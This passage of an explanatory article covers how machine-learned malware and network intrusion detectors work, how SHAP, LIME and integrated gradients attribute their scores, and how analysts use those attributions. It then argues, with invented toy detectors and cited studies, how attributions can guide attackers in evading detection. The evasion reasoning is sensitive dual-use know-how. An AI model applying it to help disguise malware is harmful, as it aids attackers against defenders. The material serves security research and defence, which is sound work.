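# Explainable intrusion detection and malware classification: how feature attributions can help attackers evade detection

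## How do learned detectors judge files and network traffic, and what is a feature attribution?

Explainable intrusion detection and explainable malware classification pair a machine-learned detector with an explanation of why it raised an alert. The detector is a model, trained on large collections of examples, that labels a file or a piece of network traffic malicious or benign. Its input is a list of features, each a measured property of the file or traffic. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number showing how much it moved the detector's score for one input. Security analysts use attributions to check alerts and decide how to respond.

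Feature attributions may also help attackers. To make a malicious program pass as harmless, an attacker has to change something about it, and an attribution ranks the properties that currently count towards a malicious verdict. How much this helps depends on what the detector measures, how the attribution method calculates its scores, and which changes the attacker can make without breaking the program.

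Intrusion detection predates the field's widespread use of machine learning. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "intrusion detection" to a paper by James Anderson in the early 1980s and the first functional system to Dorothy Denning a few years later. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match a small family of malware and usually miss anything new. Learned detectors handle new threats better, but they give an analyst less information than a signature, which identifies what it matched. According to *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026), the scores of learned malware detectors come with no account of the evidence behind them.

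### Detectors of Windows malware

A Windows program is stored on disk as a Portable Executable (PE) file. The file begins with headers that specify what kind of processor the program needs, where execution starts and how to lay the program out in memory. A section table comes next, followed by the sections themselves, which contain the machine code, the data it uses, and resources such as icons. The headers also point to a table of imports, which lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries. A parser can read all of this without running the program.

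Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records its behaviour, which takes more computing time, and some malware behaves differently when it detects the environment. Static detectors can stop a file before it ever runs. They also have to keep false alarms rare. Basciano and colleagues note that security products check so many files that they can tolerate only a very low false positive rate (the share of benign files labelled malicious).

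One common design feeds hand-built features to an ensemble of decision trees. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides a public benchmark for this design, with features from 1.1 million files and the code to compute them. Five of its eight feature groups come from parsing the PE structure: general facts about the file, its headers, the functions it imports, the functions it exports to other programs, and its sections. The other three require no knowledge of the format and summarise the file's byte values, local randomness and readable text.

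All of this has to become a list of fixed length, but there is no limit to how many function names can exist. The EMBER code handles this by hashing, which uses a fixed rule to assign each imported function to one of 1,024 slots. Two unrelated functions can share a slot, so a large attribution on a slot does not identify a single function. The complete list in the 2018 version has 2,351 numbers.

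Each decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to these numbers (such as whether the file is larger than a certain number of bytes) and ends in a leaf. The leaf's value is positive if files that reach it tend to be malicious and negative if they tend to be benign. The training procedure, gradient boosting, adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a file, the software runs it through every tree, adds up the leaf values, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys the detector chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

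For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. The feature list grew to 2,568 numbers. They trained a tree ensemble on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next twelve. It detected 94.48% of the malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. The test set held 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, so the ensemble raised roughly 3,000 false alarms and missed 16,700 malicious files.

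That number covers six file formats, including Android packages and PDFs, and the same detector ranked Windows files more accurately than the others. It is also lower than the 2018 baseline, which detected over 98% at the same false positive rate, but the older test was easier because Anderson and Roth kept only malware that more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged, whereas Joyce and colleagues required five products. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had caught at first. The chance that the detector scored a random malicious file above a random benign one was about 95% for these files, compared with over 99% on the ordinary test set. That is still good ranking, but at a 1% false positive rate, a drop of that size can mean the detector misses much more malware.

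The main alternative is to train a neural network on the file's bytes instead of on hand-built features. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) had a practical reason for doing this in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. Malware often breaks the rules of the PE format, so a parser for malicious files takes a lot of expert work to write and maintain. Their network, MalConv, reads up to about two million bytes of a file.

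1. An embedding layer replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers. The raw value would mislead the network, because byte 65 is not "closer" to byte 66 than to byte 200 in any sense that matters for what a program does.
2. A set of 128 filters passes over the file in windows of 500 bytes. Each filter is a learned pattern detector, and a second set of learned weights (a gate) scales its response up or down.
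3. Global max-pooling keeps only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the file it occurred, and discards the rest.
4. A small final network turns the 128 surviving responses into a score.

The third step, max-pooling, suits PE files because a compiler can arrange the parts of a program in almost any order without changing what the program does, so a pattern should count the same wherever it sits. Informative content may also appear only once in a very large file, and averaging over all the windows would dilute it. Max-pooling also makes it possible to trace a verdict to parts of the file, which Raff and colleagues wanted from the start. Each filter's response comes from one window, so MalConv's verdict traces back to at most 128 stretches of the file. When they mapped those stretches in 224 files, around 60% lay in the PE header and the rest in code, data and resources.

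Hand-built features remain competitive with raw bytes. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind their dataset and got a detection rate of 97.3% at 1% false positives, slightly below that of their untuned trees. In a more thorough comparison, *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files, which date from 2017 or earlier. On held-out files from the same period, the EMBER trees and MalConv both had an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and 1 is perfect). On files dated 2019 to 2022, the trees fell to 0.78 and MalConv to 0.52.

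Newer architectures improve on MalConv. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) adapted a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It classified 98.35% of their test files correctly, against 95.71% for MalConv on the same input. They did not test whether it stays accurate on files from after the training period. In Ponte and colleagues' comparison, MalConv was highly accurate on files from the training period but fell well behind the trees on later files.

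### Detectors of network attacks

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or a network for signs of a security problem. Network traffic consists of packets, each with a header (addresses, protocol, length and so on) followed by content. A detector can score packet headers as they arrive. It can also group the packets that two endpoints exchange into a flow and score a summary of that flow, using features such as how long the exchange lasted, how many bytes went each way, what service it used and how many similar connections the same host had recently. Neither approach requires the content of the packets, which encryption often hides.

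Mane and Rao (2021), in *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, give a typical small example. They used NSL-KDD, a public set of labelled connections derived from a 1999 competition, with 42 features per connection. Three features, such as the protocol, are categories. A neural network needs numbers, but numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 would imply an order that does not exist, so Mane and Rao gave each category its own yes-or-no input, for a total of 122 inputs. Their network has three hidden layers of 1,024, 768 and 512 units and two outputs, normal and attack.

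The detector classified 82.4% of test connections correctly. Of the connections it flagged, 96.4% were real attacks, but it caught only 71.3% of the attacks in the test set. The test traffic dates from the 1990s, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current product performs. The design is still common, though. A neural network too complicated for people to read classifies connections from a table of their features, and an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME explains each alert.

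### Feature attributions and the Shapley value

A local explanation is an attribution for one input, such as a file or a connection. A global explanation summarises attributions over many inputs to show which features the detector relies on in general.

The most popular way to compute attributions is based on the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for fairly dividing a payoff that several players earn together. Players join the game one at a time, and each is credited with how much the payoff rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. For a detector, the players are the features and the payoff is the score.

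Let $F$ be the set of all features and $f(x)$ the detector's score for an input $x$. For any subset $S$ of the features, let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect if one knew only the values in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected score when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the features before $i$ and $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways to order those after it, out of $|F|!$ orders in all. With just two features, $a$ and $b$, the value of $a$ is the average of what it adds alone, $v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)$, and what it adds once $b$ is known, $v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})$. Averaging matters because features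 interact. A property that looks harmless alone may look malicious when combined with others, so its credit depends on the order in which features are added.

The quantity $v(\varnothing)$ is the baseline, the score one would expect before knowing anything about the input. In practice it is the detector's average score over some background collection of files or connections. Attributions always sum to the score minus the baseline:

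$$\sum_{i \in F} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$ because, in any single order of arrival, the steps take the expected score from $v(\varnothing)$ to $f(x)$, and averaging over orders preserves that total. An attribution is therefore always relative to the baseline $v(\varnothing)$. If the background collection is mostly malware, the baseline is high, and the attributions for a malicious file add up to less than they would against a benign background. Attributions also depend on the scale of the score, and software for tree ensembles often explains the raw sum of the leaves rather than the score between 0 and 1.

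Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and several earlier explanation methods together under the name SHAP. They justify Shapley values by showing that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency requires that if a detector changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution does not fall.

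The formula takes too much computation to use directly because it runs over every subset of the other features. Even the 122 inputs of Mane and Rao's network have about 5 × 10³⁶ subsets, and for the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 the number of subsets has 774 digits. Every practical method therefore uses a shortcut, and the methods differ in what information about the detector they require.

- TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values without going through the subsets one by one, so it suits detectors like the EMBER ensembles.
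- Deep SHAP is for neural networks, and it passes the difference between the network's response to the input and its response to reference inputs backwards through the layers, with rules from an earlier method, DeepLIFT.
- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the detector's outputs, and fits a simple model (usually linear) to them, with more weight on the copies that are closest to the original.
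- Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference input to the real one, averages how sensitive the score is to each feature along the way, and multiplies by how far that feature moved.

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the detector's outputs. Kernel SHAP is a version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee built from LIME's regression by choosing the weights so that the fit recovers Shapley values. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees. Integrated gradients needs the network's gradients, so it cannot be applied directly to a tree ensemble, whose score jumps at each threshold and is flat in between. Integrated gradients resembles SHAP in that its attributions add up to the detector's score minus the score of a reference input, which is often a row of zeros. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues call this property completeness in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers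 Using Explainability* (2020). LIME in its original form does not guarantee it, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies this as the main difference between LIME and SHAP.

Computing $v(S)$ involves a further approximation. A detector cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so the software has to fill them in, and Kernel SHAP does this as if features were independent. The features of a PE file are related. For example, adding text to a program also changes its size and byte statistics. The attribution therefore depends partly on the detector's scores for combinations of features that no real file has.

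### Evasion

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector labels it benign, without stopping the input from doing harm. Researchers report an evasion rate, which is the share of previously detected malicious inputs that the detector labels benign after the change.

Evading a malware detector is difficult mostly because changing a real program is harder than changing the numbers a detector receives. Feature space is the set of possible lists of numbers that a detector could receive, and problem space is the set of real files or real traffic. Lowering a score is easy in feature space, where an attacker can replace any number with any other. But the attacker has to deliver a program, and a program with the desired numbers may not exist, or may exist but no longer work.

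Research on fooling image classifiers seldom has to worry about whether the changed input still works. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that every pixel of a picture can be set to another valid colour and the result is still a valid picture. Changing an arbitrary byte in a program's machine code may make the program crash or do something its author didn't intend. They add that pixels are all equally easy to change, while a malware detector uses many types of feature, some much harder to alter than others, and many linked so that changing one changes several. Network attacks have similar constraints: the traffic must still follow the protocol, the attack must still reach its target, and the attacker controls only one end of the conversation. So an experiment that edits only feature lists can give, at best, an upper estimate of what an attacker could do with those features. Finding out whether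 an attack works requires building the changed program and running it.

An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the detector. With white-box access, attackers know its internals, such as its trees or network weights, and can compute any attribution. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see outputs, which may be a full score or just the label "malicious" or "benign". Black-box attackers can train a substitute model, a detector of their own that stands in for the target. Because they have white-box access to the substitute, they can explain it and test changes against it in private before trying the result on the target. This often works to some degree because detectors trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, but the substitute may rely on different features.

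Substitute models also complicate the claim that explanations help attackers. If attackers can compute passable attributions on a detector of their own, they may gain little from released explanations, which are those that a defender's system shows, stores or sends to someone. The quantity to measure is therefore uplift, which is how much an explanation raises the evasion rate above that of the best attack with the same access and effort but no explanation.

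## What do security analysts use attributions for, and do they help?

In a large organisation, alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of staff. First-tier analysts sort incoming alerts, second-tier analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and third-tier analysts do forensic work and search for threats the detectors missed.

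Most alerts are false. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Even good detectors produce ratios like this because attacks are rare. If one connection in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of benign connections raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Overloaded analysts cope by skimming for high severity scores or suppressing whole categories of alert, and attackers can go unnoticed among the ignored alerts. An explanation that helps analysts dismiss false alarms quickly and correctly could therefore save more work than one that helps them confirm attacks.

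### One alert from triage to closure

Suppose a detector gives the traffic from one office computer a score of 0.91, against a baseline of 0.10, and shows the analyst this attribution (the features and numbers are invented):

| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Number of other machines contacted in the last minute | +0.46 |
| Share of connections that got no reply | +0.21 |
| Average length of a connection | +0.19 |
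| Time of day | −0.05 |

The values add up to 0.81, the difference between the score and the baseline. A first-tier analyst can see from them that the score is high mainly because the computer contacted many others and got few answers. An intruder mapping the network could cause this, but so could the IT department's inventory software, which contacts every machine to find out what is there. So the analyst looks up what the computer is for. If it runs the inventory software, the analyst closes the alert as a false alarm, and if it belongs to an accountant, the analyst passes the alert on.

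The attribution saved the analyst some searching, but the analyst based the decision on a fact that was not available to the detector. The +0.46 measures how much the number of machines raised the score, and it would be just as large if the traffic were harmless.

A second-tier analyst can use the same attribution to choose what to inspect, such as the few machines that did reply, and to judge whether to believe the alert. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker probes a network to find out which services are reachable. A port scan alert is more believable if the attribution highlights many short connections and few successful logins, which are typical of port scans. If the attribution gave most of the credit to the time of day, the analyst would have reason to doubt the detector.

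If the alert turns out to be a real intrusion, someone has to write a report, perhaps for a regulator or a court. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, require explanations in such reports to reflect how the detector works, come out the same when another investigator repeats the calculation, and make sense to people who don't know machine learning. They chose SHAP with a tree ensemble, for which software can compute the values exactly. To avoid processing the original evidence, they trained the detector on synthetic traffic, and it had an F1 score of 0.96 on real traffic. The attributions for three types of attack were consistent between synthetic and real examples. These results don't show whether the explanations make sense to people who don't know machine learning, which would take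 a test with investigators or lawyers.

### What developers need

After closing an alert, the analyst can report the verdict to the people who maintain the detector. If the same feature has the highest attribution in dozens of dismissed alerts, the detector may rely on it too heavily.

Bhusal and colleagues distinguish the developer's use of attributions from the analyst's. An analyst wants to know whether to act on one alert, and an explanation lets them decide without trusting the score blindly. A developer wants to know whether the detector relies on real signs of malware or on accidents of the training data, and needs attributions for many inputs to find out. For example, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of CICIDS-2017, a popular collection of labelled traffic,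 which found that labelling errors made some attacks recognisable from a single feature. A detector can get excellent test results on that data by learning the error. A global explanation would reveal the problem by attributing the detection of those attacks almost entirely to one feature.

Developers also know how the feature list works and have time to run further tests. Front-line analysts have a queue to work through and need features that correspond to something they can look up. For example, an analyst can't tell from a large attribution on one of EMBER's hashed slots which imported function to look for, though a developer can still learn something from it.

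Attributions do little to help an analyst when the detector misses an attack, because there is no alert to explain. Bouke and colleagues left two families of attack out of their detectors' training data, then tested the detectors on 159 flows from those families. The detectors caught none. A developer could compute attributions for those flows, but only after someone had found the attacks by other means.

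### Studies with people

Bouke and colleagues also write that rule-based explanations raised analysts' alert-validation rates from 61% to 94%. They cite Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues (2021), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems*, but that paper contains neither number, and its study had no participants. Mahbooba and colleagues trained a decision tree on network data from a 1999 competition, ranked its features, extracted if-then rules from it, and compared its accuracy with that of two other kinds of model. They argued that network administrators would find the rules easy to understand, but didn't test this. Unless the numbers have another source, they are not evidence about analysts.

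The best measured effect comes from a small experiment with non-experts. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that suggests which information to look at for each alert, such as packet counts or payload details. The assistant learned from simulated analysts because they had no records of real ones at work. Thirteen people, none of them SOC analysts, classified intrusion events with and without it. With the assistant, their accuracy improved by 21.1% and they took 24% less time per alert, and both differences were statistically significant.

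It's hard to say how much of this came from attributions. The assistant showed SHAP values as evidence for and against each type of attack, but it also showed statistics about the features and suggested what to look at, and the result reflects all three together. Singh and colleagues deliberately designed it not to recommend an answer, because earlier research had found that people can rely too much on an AI's recommendation when it comes with an explanation. Many products give a verdict with the explanation, so their users may behave differently. Experienced analysts may also gain less than novices, since they already know where to look.

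Experts have been less enthusiastic. In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh showed nine domain experts LIME explanations for a detector that was over 99% accurate. The experts' views of the explanations varied, and Durojaye and Naiseh concluded that the explanations needed to be more reliable and easier to trust. Bhusal and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and interviewed security experts about the results. Bhusal and colleagues judged the usability of existing methods to be very poor, partly because the explanations often didn't fit what the experts knew about the attacks.

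That mismatch may arise because the explanation describes the detector inaccurately, or because the detector really does rely on odd features. The second case would frustrate an analyst, but a developer would want to know about it.

Other research on practitioners also suggests that they need more than a ranking of features. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) cite such work, including a 2023 study by Mink and colleagues, for the conclusion that explanations must support verification and investigation to be useful in security work. In the invented example above, the attribution would be more useful to the analyst if it came with a link to the computer's owner and purpose.

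### How reliable are the attributions?

All of these uses assume that the attribution fairly explains why the score was high. Two critiques from 2026 challenge this assumption, one for malware and one for network traffic.

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) focus on how SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown. *Interventional* SHAP draws their values at random from other files, which produces the mixtures of features mentioned earlier that no real file has. *Conditional* SHAP fills in only values that are plausible given the known features, which avoids these mixtures but creates other problems.

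Suppose $m$ features all carry the same information and the detector uses only one of them. When conditional SHAP adds features one at a time, the first of the $m$ to arrive reveals what all the others would have said. It gets all the credit and the rest get none. Each feature arrives first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each ends up with an equal share:

$$\phi_j = \frac{f(x) - v(\varnothing)}{m}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, m$$

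The feature that the detector uses therefore loses most of its credit when $m$ is large, and the others gain credit even though changing them would not affect the score.

A weaker relationship between features is enough to cause trouble. If the detector uses only feature $B$, and feature $R$ merely tends to go along with it, then the conditional attribution of $R$ is

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

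This is half the difference between the average score of files that share this value of $R$ and the average score of all files. Its sign depends on the collection of files. Suppose $R$ records whether a program displays a company logo, which the detector never uses. With the same detector, the logo counts towards a malicious verdict if the programs with logos in the collection are mostly malware that imitates real products, and against one if they are mostly genuine products.

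Mohseni and colleagues then looked for these relationships in two real collections of Windows files, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, and found strong correlations among the features that summarise a file's bytes, local randomness and text. They also added exact copies of features to the EMBER-2018 data, which left the models' accuracy unchanged. With one type of tree ensemble, the total attribution of 20 original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06 when each had a copy, close to the predicted half. With another type, the changes were erratic, and some groups of features lost over 80% of their attribution while a few gained.

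The experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematics. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the erratic results by how the software chooses between identical features when it builds trees, which happens during training. If the new trees used the copies, the copies deserved some credit. An analyst could also partly correct the problem by adding up the attributions of related features. The originals and copies together totaled 4.32, close to the 4.08 that the originals had alone, so the sum would be roughly right for the group.

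The critique also matters less for developers. Interventional SHAP gives no credit to a feature that the detector doesn't use, because changing that feature never changes the score. It can therefore show developers which features the detector relies on, although the result still depends on those unrealistic mixtures. An analyst is more likely to read the attribution as a description of what the malware does, and neither version of SHAP guarantees that this reading is correct. Mohseni and colleagues recommend using SHAP as a limited diagnostic, with the background data stated and the results checked by someone who knows malware.

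El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem with unrealistic inputs in network intrusion detection. Explanation software may give the detector traffic that breaks the rules of the protocol, or in which the average packet is longer than the longest one. They modified four attribution methods to control these inputs better, and compared them with the standard versions on four traffic datasets and three types of detector.

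LIME's results changed the most. In six of twelve comparisons, standard LIME gave the same top features every time it explained the same input. The controlled version's top features had an average overlap of only 0.575 between runs, where 1 means identical. Another test replaced the top features with average values to check whether features with larger attributions affected the score more. The two versions of LIME gave opposite answers in five of the twelve comparisons.

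This means that an analyst can't take repeatability as a sign of accuracy. It doesn't establish which version is right, because the controlled one changed both how LIME samples inputs and how it corrects invalid ones. SHAP differed less between the two versions. Its results were perfectly repeatable in both, and its average score on the replacement test for the neural networks was 0.63 in the standard version and 0.62 in the controlled one.

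The choice of method made a large difference too. On average, the top-five feature lists from two different combinations of detector and method shared only about two features. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because different detectors can rely on different features. But when El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network, the two rankings were essentially unrelated (correlation −0.137). An analyst who starts with the top feature would often start with a different one if the vendor had chosen another method.

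Bouke and colleagues found that feature rankings were much more stable when they kept the method the same. They trained one type of tree ensemble on five overlapping portions of each data set and ranked the features by SHAP value. The average correlation between rankings was 0.84 to 0.94 on three data sets. A SOC that uses only one method will therefore see consistent explanations, but may never find out that another method would have highlighted different features.

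### What withholding attributions would cost

Developers have the clearest need for attributions, but most restrictions would hurt them the least, because they can compute attributions on their own copy of the detector regardless of what the product shows analysts or customers. A ban on computing attributions at all would remove a good way to catch errors that don't show up in test accuracy, like the one in CICIDS-2017.

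Without attributions, a forensic report would mainly lack a reason for each flagged connection that another investigator could check. An organisation could reduce this problem by storing attributions securely and giving them only to the people handling a case. If it discarded them, investigators would need the original detector and background data to reproduce them later, and the detector may have changed several times by then.

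The effect of losing attributions is least certain for front-line analysts, who read them most often. They would still have the score, the logs and whatever they know about the machines involved, but they would have to work out for themselves where to look first, and a busy team may fall back on skimming alerts by severity. Each alert would take roughly 32% longer without attributions, if we generously assume that professionals save as much time as the non-experts in Singh and colleagues' experiment and that all of the saving comes from attributions.

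The true harm from withholding attributions could be much smaller, and for some alerts withholding them could help, since a misleading attribution can persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Researchers could settle this with a trial in which professional analysts handle the same alerts with and without attributions, recording their decisions and how long they take. Such trials are feasible. Ndichu and colleagues list a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for analysts, among the evidence on alert handling.

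## Why can an attribution tell an attacker which feature to change?

The same attribution that helps an analyst check an alert can help an attacker decide what to change. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 papers and identified three groups who use explanations: analysts and other users of a detector, its developers, and attackers. They note that users and attackers handle explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) also warn that attackers who know which features matter most can design more effective attacks.

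The argument that explanations are dual-use, meaning that they help attackers as well as defenders, has three steps, and each depends on assumptions that can be false.

1. The attribution identifies the features that raised the score. This assumes that the explanation method describes the detector accurately and that its baseline suits the attacker's question.
2. Changing one of those features lowers the score, and changing the one with the largest attribution lowers it most. This assumes that a feature's share of the score equals the drop in the score when that feature alone changes. The attacker also has to know which way to change it. An attribution of +0.19 for average connection length doesn't show whether the connections were too long or too short.
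3. An attacker who starts with the largest attribution therefore needs fewer changes, or fewer attempts, to get below the alert threshold. This assumes that the attacker can change the feature without breaking the program, and has no cheaper way to find out what to change.

Rosenberg and colleagues made this argument in 2020 and designed an attack based on it. They criticised earlier attacks for using a single algorithm both to choose features and to alter them. Those attacks treated all features alike, and the resulting programs didn't run. Their own attack separates these steps. An attribution ranks the features of one malicious file, and a person then picks high-ranking features that are easy to change. Attackers want to make few changes because each one takes manual work and may make the file unusual enough for an anomaly detector to flag.

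### A detector that adds up its features

Suppose a malware detector checks three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, which count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. (The detector is invented.) Its score is

$$f = 1 + 3A + 2B + C$$

and it raises an alert at 5 or more. A malicious program has all three features, so it scores 7. The baseline is a program with none of them, which scores 1. The Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. No averaging is really necessary here, because each feature adds the same number of points whichever others are present.

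Removing A lowers the score to 4 and clears the alert. Removing only B leaves a score of 5 and removing only C leaves 6, so the alert stays on. An attacker with the attribution succeeds on the first try, while one who tests features one at a time in random order has a one in three chance of doing so and needs two tries on average. The gap widens as features are added. If only one feature in 100 clears the alert on its own, random testing takes about 50 tries on average.

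Now suppose the program needs A to do its job. The attacker has to lower the score by more than 2 points using only B and C, which are worth 2 and 1, so removing both is necessary and sufficient. The attribution still helps the attacker work this out, but only if they also know the score and the threshold.

The attributions depend on the baseline, even for this simple detector. If the baseline program has A but not B or C, perhaps because the background collection is mostly malware, the baseline score is 4 and the attributions become 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. An attacker who follows them starts with B and fails. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes a baseline better suited to questions about change, made up of inputs that resemble the one being explained but get the opposite label. It also adds a direction of change for each feature, which ordinary SHAP values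 lack.

### A detector with overlapping features

A second invented detector has the score

$$f = 1 + 2A + 4\,(B \text{ or } C)$$

where "B or C" counts as 1 if at least one of the two is present. It raises an alert at 6 or more. The same malicious program scores 7 again, and a program with none of the features scores 1, so there are again 6 points to share out. A always adds 2. Whichever of B and C comes first adds 4, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of all orders, so each gets 2. All three features therefore have the same attribution, but removing them has very different effects:

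| Features removed | Additive detector | Overlapping detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7, alert | 7, alert |
| A | 4, no alert | 5, no alert |
| B | 5, alert | 7, alert |
| C | 6, alert | 7, alert |
| B and C | 4, no alert | 3, no alert |

With the overlapping detector, an attacker who follows the attribution does no better than one who guesses. Yet both detectors raise an alert exactly when A is present along with B, C or both, so the same changes evade both. The attributions differ only because the detectors compute different scores.

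The attribution can even rank the most useful feature to change last. Suppose "B or C" is worth 6 points instead of 4, and the threshold rises to 8. B and C now have attributions of 3 each, ahead of A with 2, but removing A is still the only single change that clears the alert. An attacker who tests the features separately, starting with the highest attribution, reaches A last. An attacker who keeps each change before trying the next would remove both B and C, which clears the alert but takes one more change than necessary.

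An attribution divides up a score, and that is a different task from predicting the effect of a change. The attacker wants to know how far the score falls when feature $i$ goes and everything else stays:

$$f(\text{all features}) - f(\text{all features except } i)$$

A Shapley value includes this quantity, but only for the orders in which feature $i$ comes last. Those orders make up a third of the average with three features, but less than 0.04% with the 2,568 features of EMBER2024. The rest of the average measures what the feature adds to inputs that lack some of the other features. Averaging makes no difference if a feature adds the same amount every time, as in the additive detector, but it can make a large difference if features overlap.

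Features in real network data probably overlap. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) deleted the features that several explanation methods ranked highest, and in some cases the detectors' accuracy didn't fall. The paper explains this by hidden relationships among the features.

### How badly can the prediction fail?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result about SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to features that can take many values and to flexible families of models, such as neural networks. For any attribution a feature could receive, and any way the score could respond to small changes in that feature, some model in the family has both. So nobody can reliably tell from the attribution alone whether raising the feature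 would raise the score, lower it or do nothing. This is because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves near the baseline, which may be far from the input, and a flexible model can behave quite differently there.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none from security. They tested whether an attribution could predict the effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features, which can change in only one way, but the overlapping detector shows that attributions can mislead for these features too.

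A test on security data gave a more favourable result for attackers. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) graded six explanation methods by deleting the features each ranked highest and recording how quickly the network's confidence in its original label fell. They reasoned that a good explanation should identify the features the network's prediction depends on. An attacker wants to find those same features, so the test also roughly measures how useful an explanation is for evasion.

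One of the networks Warnecke and colleagues tested detected malicious PDF documents from 135 features. Deleting 25 features chosen with integrated gradients or plain gradients was enough to eliminate its confidence. SHAP was much less effective. The area under the curve of remaining confidence was 0.57 for SHAP and 0.21 for integrated gradients, where a lower value means confidence fell faster. "Deleting" a feature meant setting a number to zero, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have made a working document without those features.

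The two sets of results are compatible because Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature slightly, while Warnecke and colleagues set many features to zero. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output for the original input and its output when every feature is zero, even if the individual attributions are wrong. Attributions should therefore be more useful to an attacker who can make many large changes than to an attacker limited to one small change.

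### Gradients and counterfactual explanations

For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Its sign shows which way to move the feature to lower the score. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient is the list of weights, while an attribution multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. A feature with a small weight can therefore have the largest attribution if its value is far from the baseline.

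Gradients can also detect overlap. Yes-or-no features don't have small changes, but one can replace "B or C" with $B + C - BC$, which has the same value whenever the features are 0 or 1 and also allows values in between. For the overlapping detector, this gives

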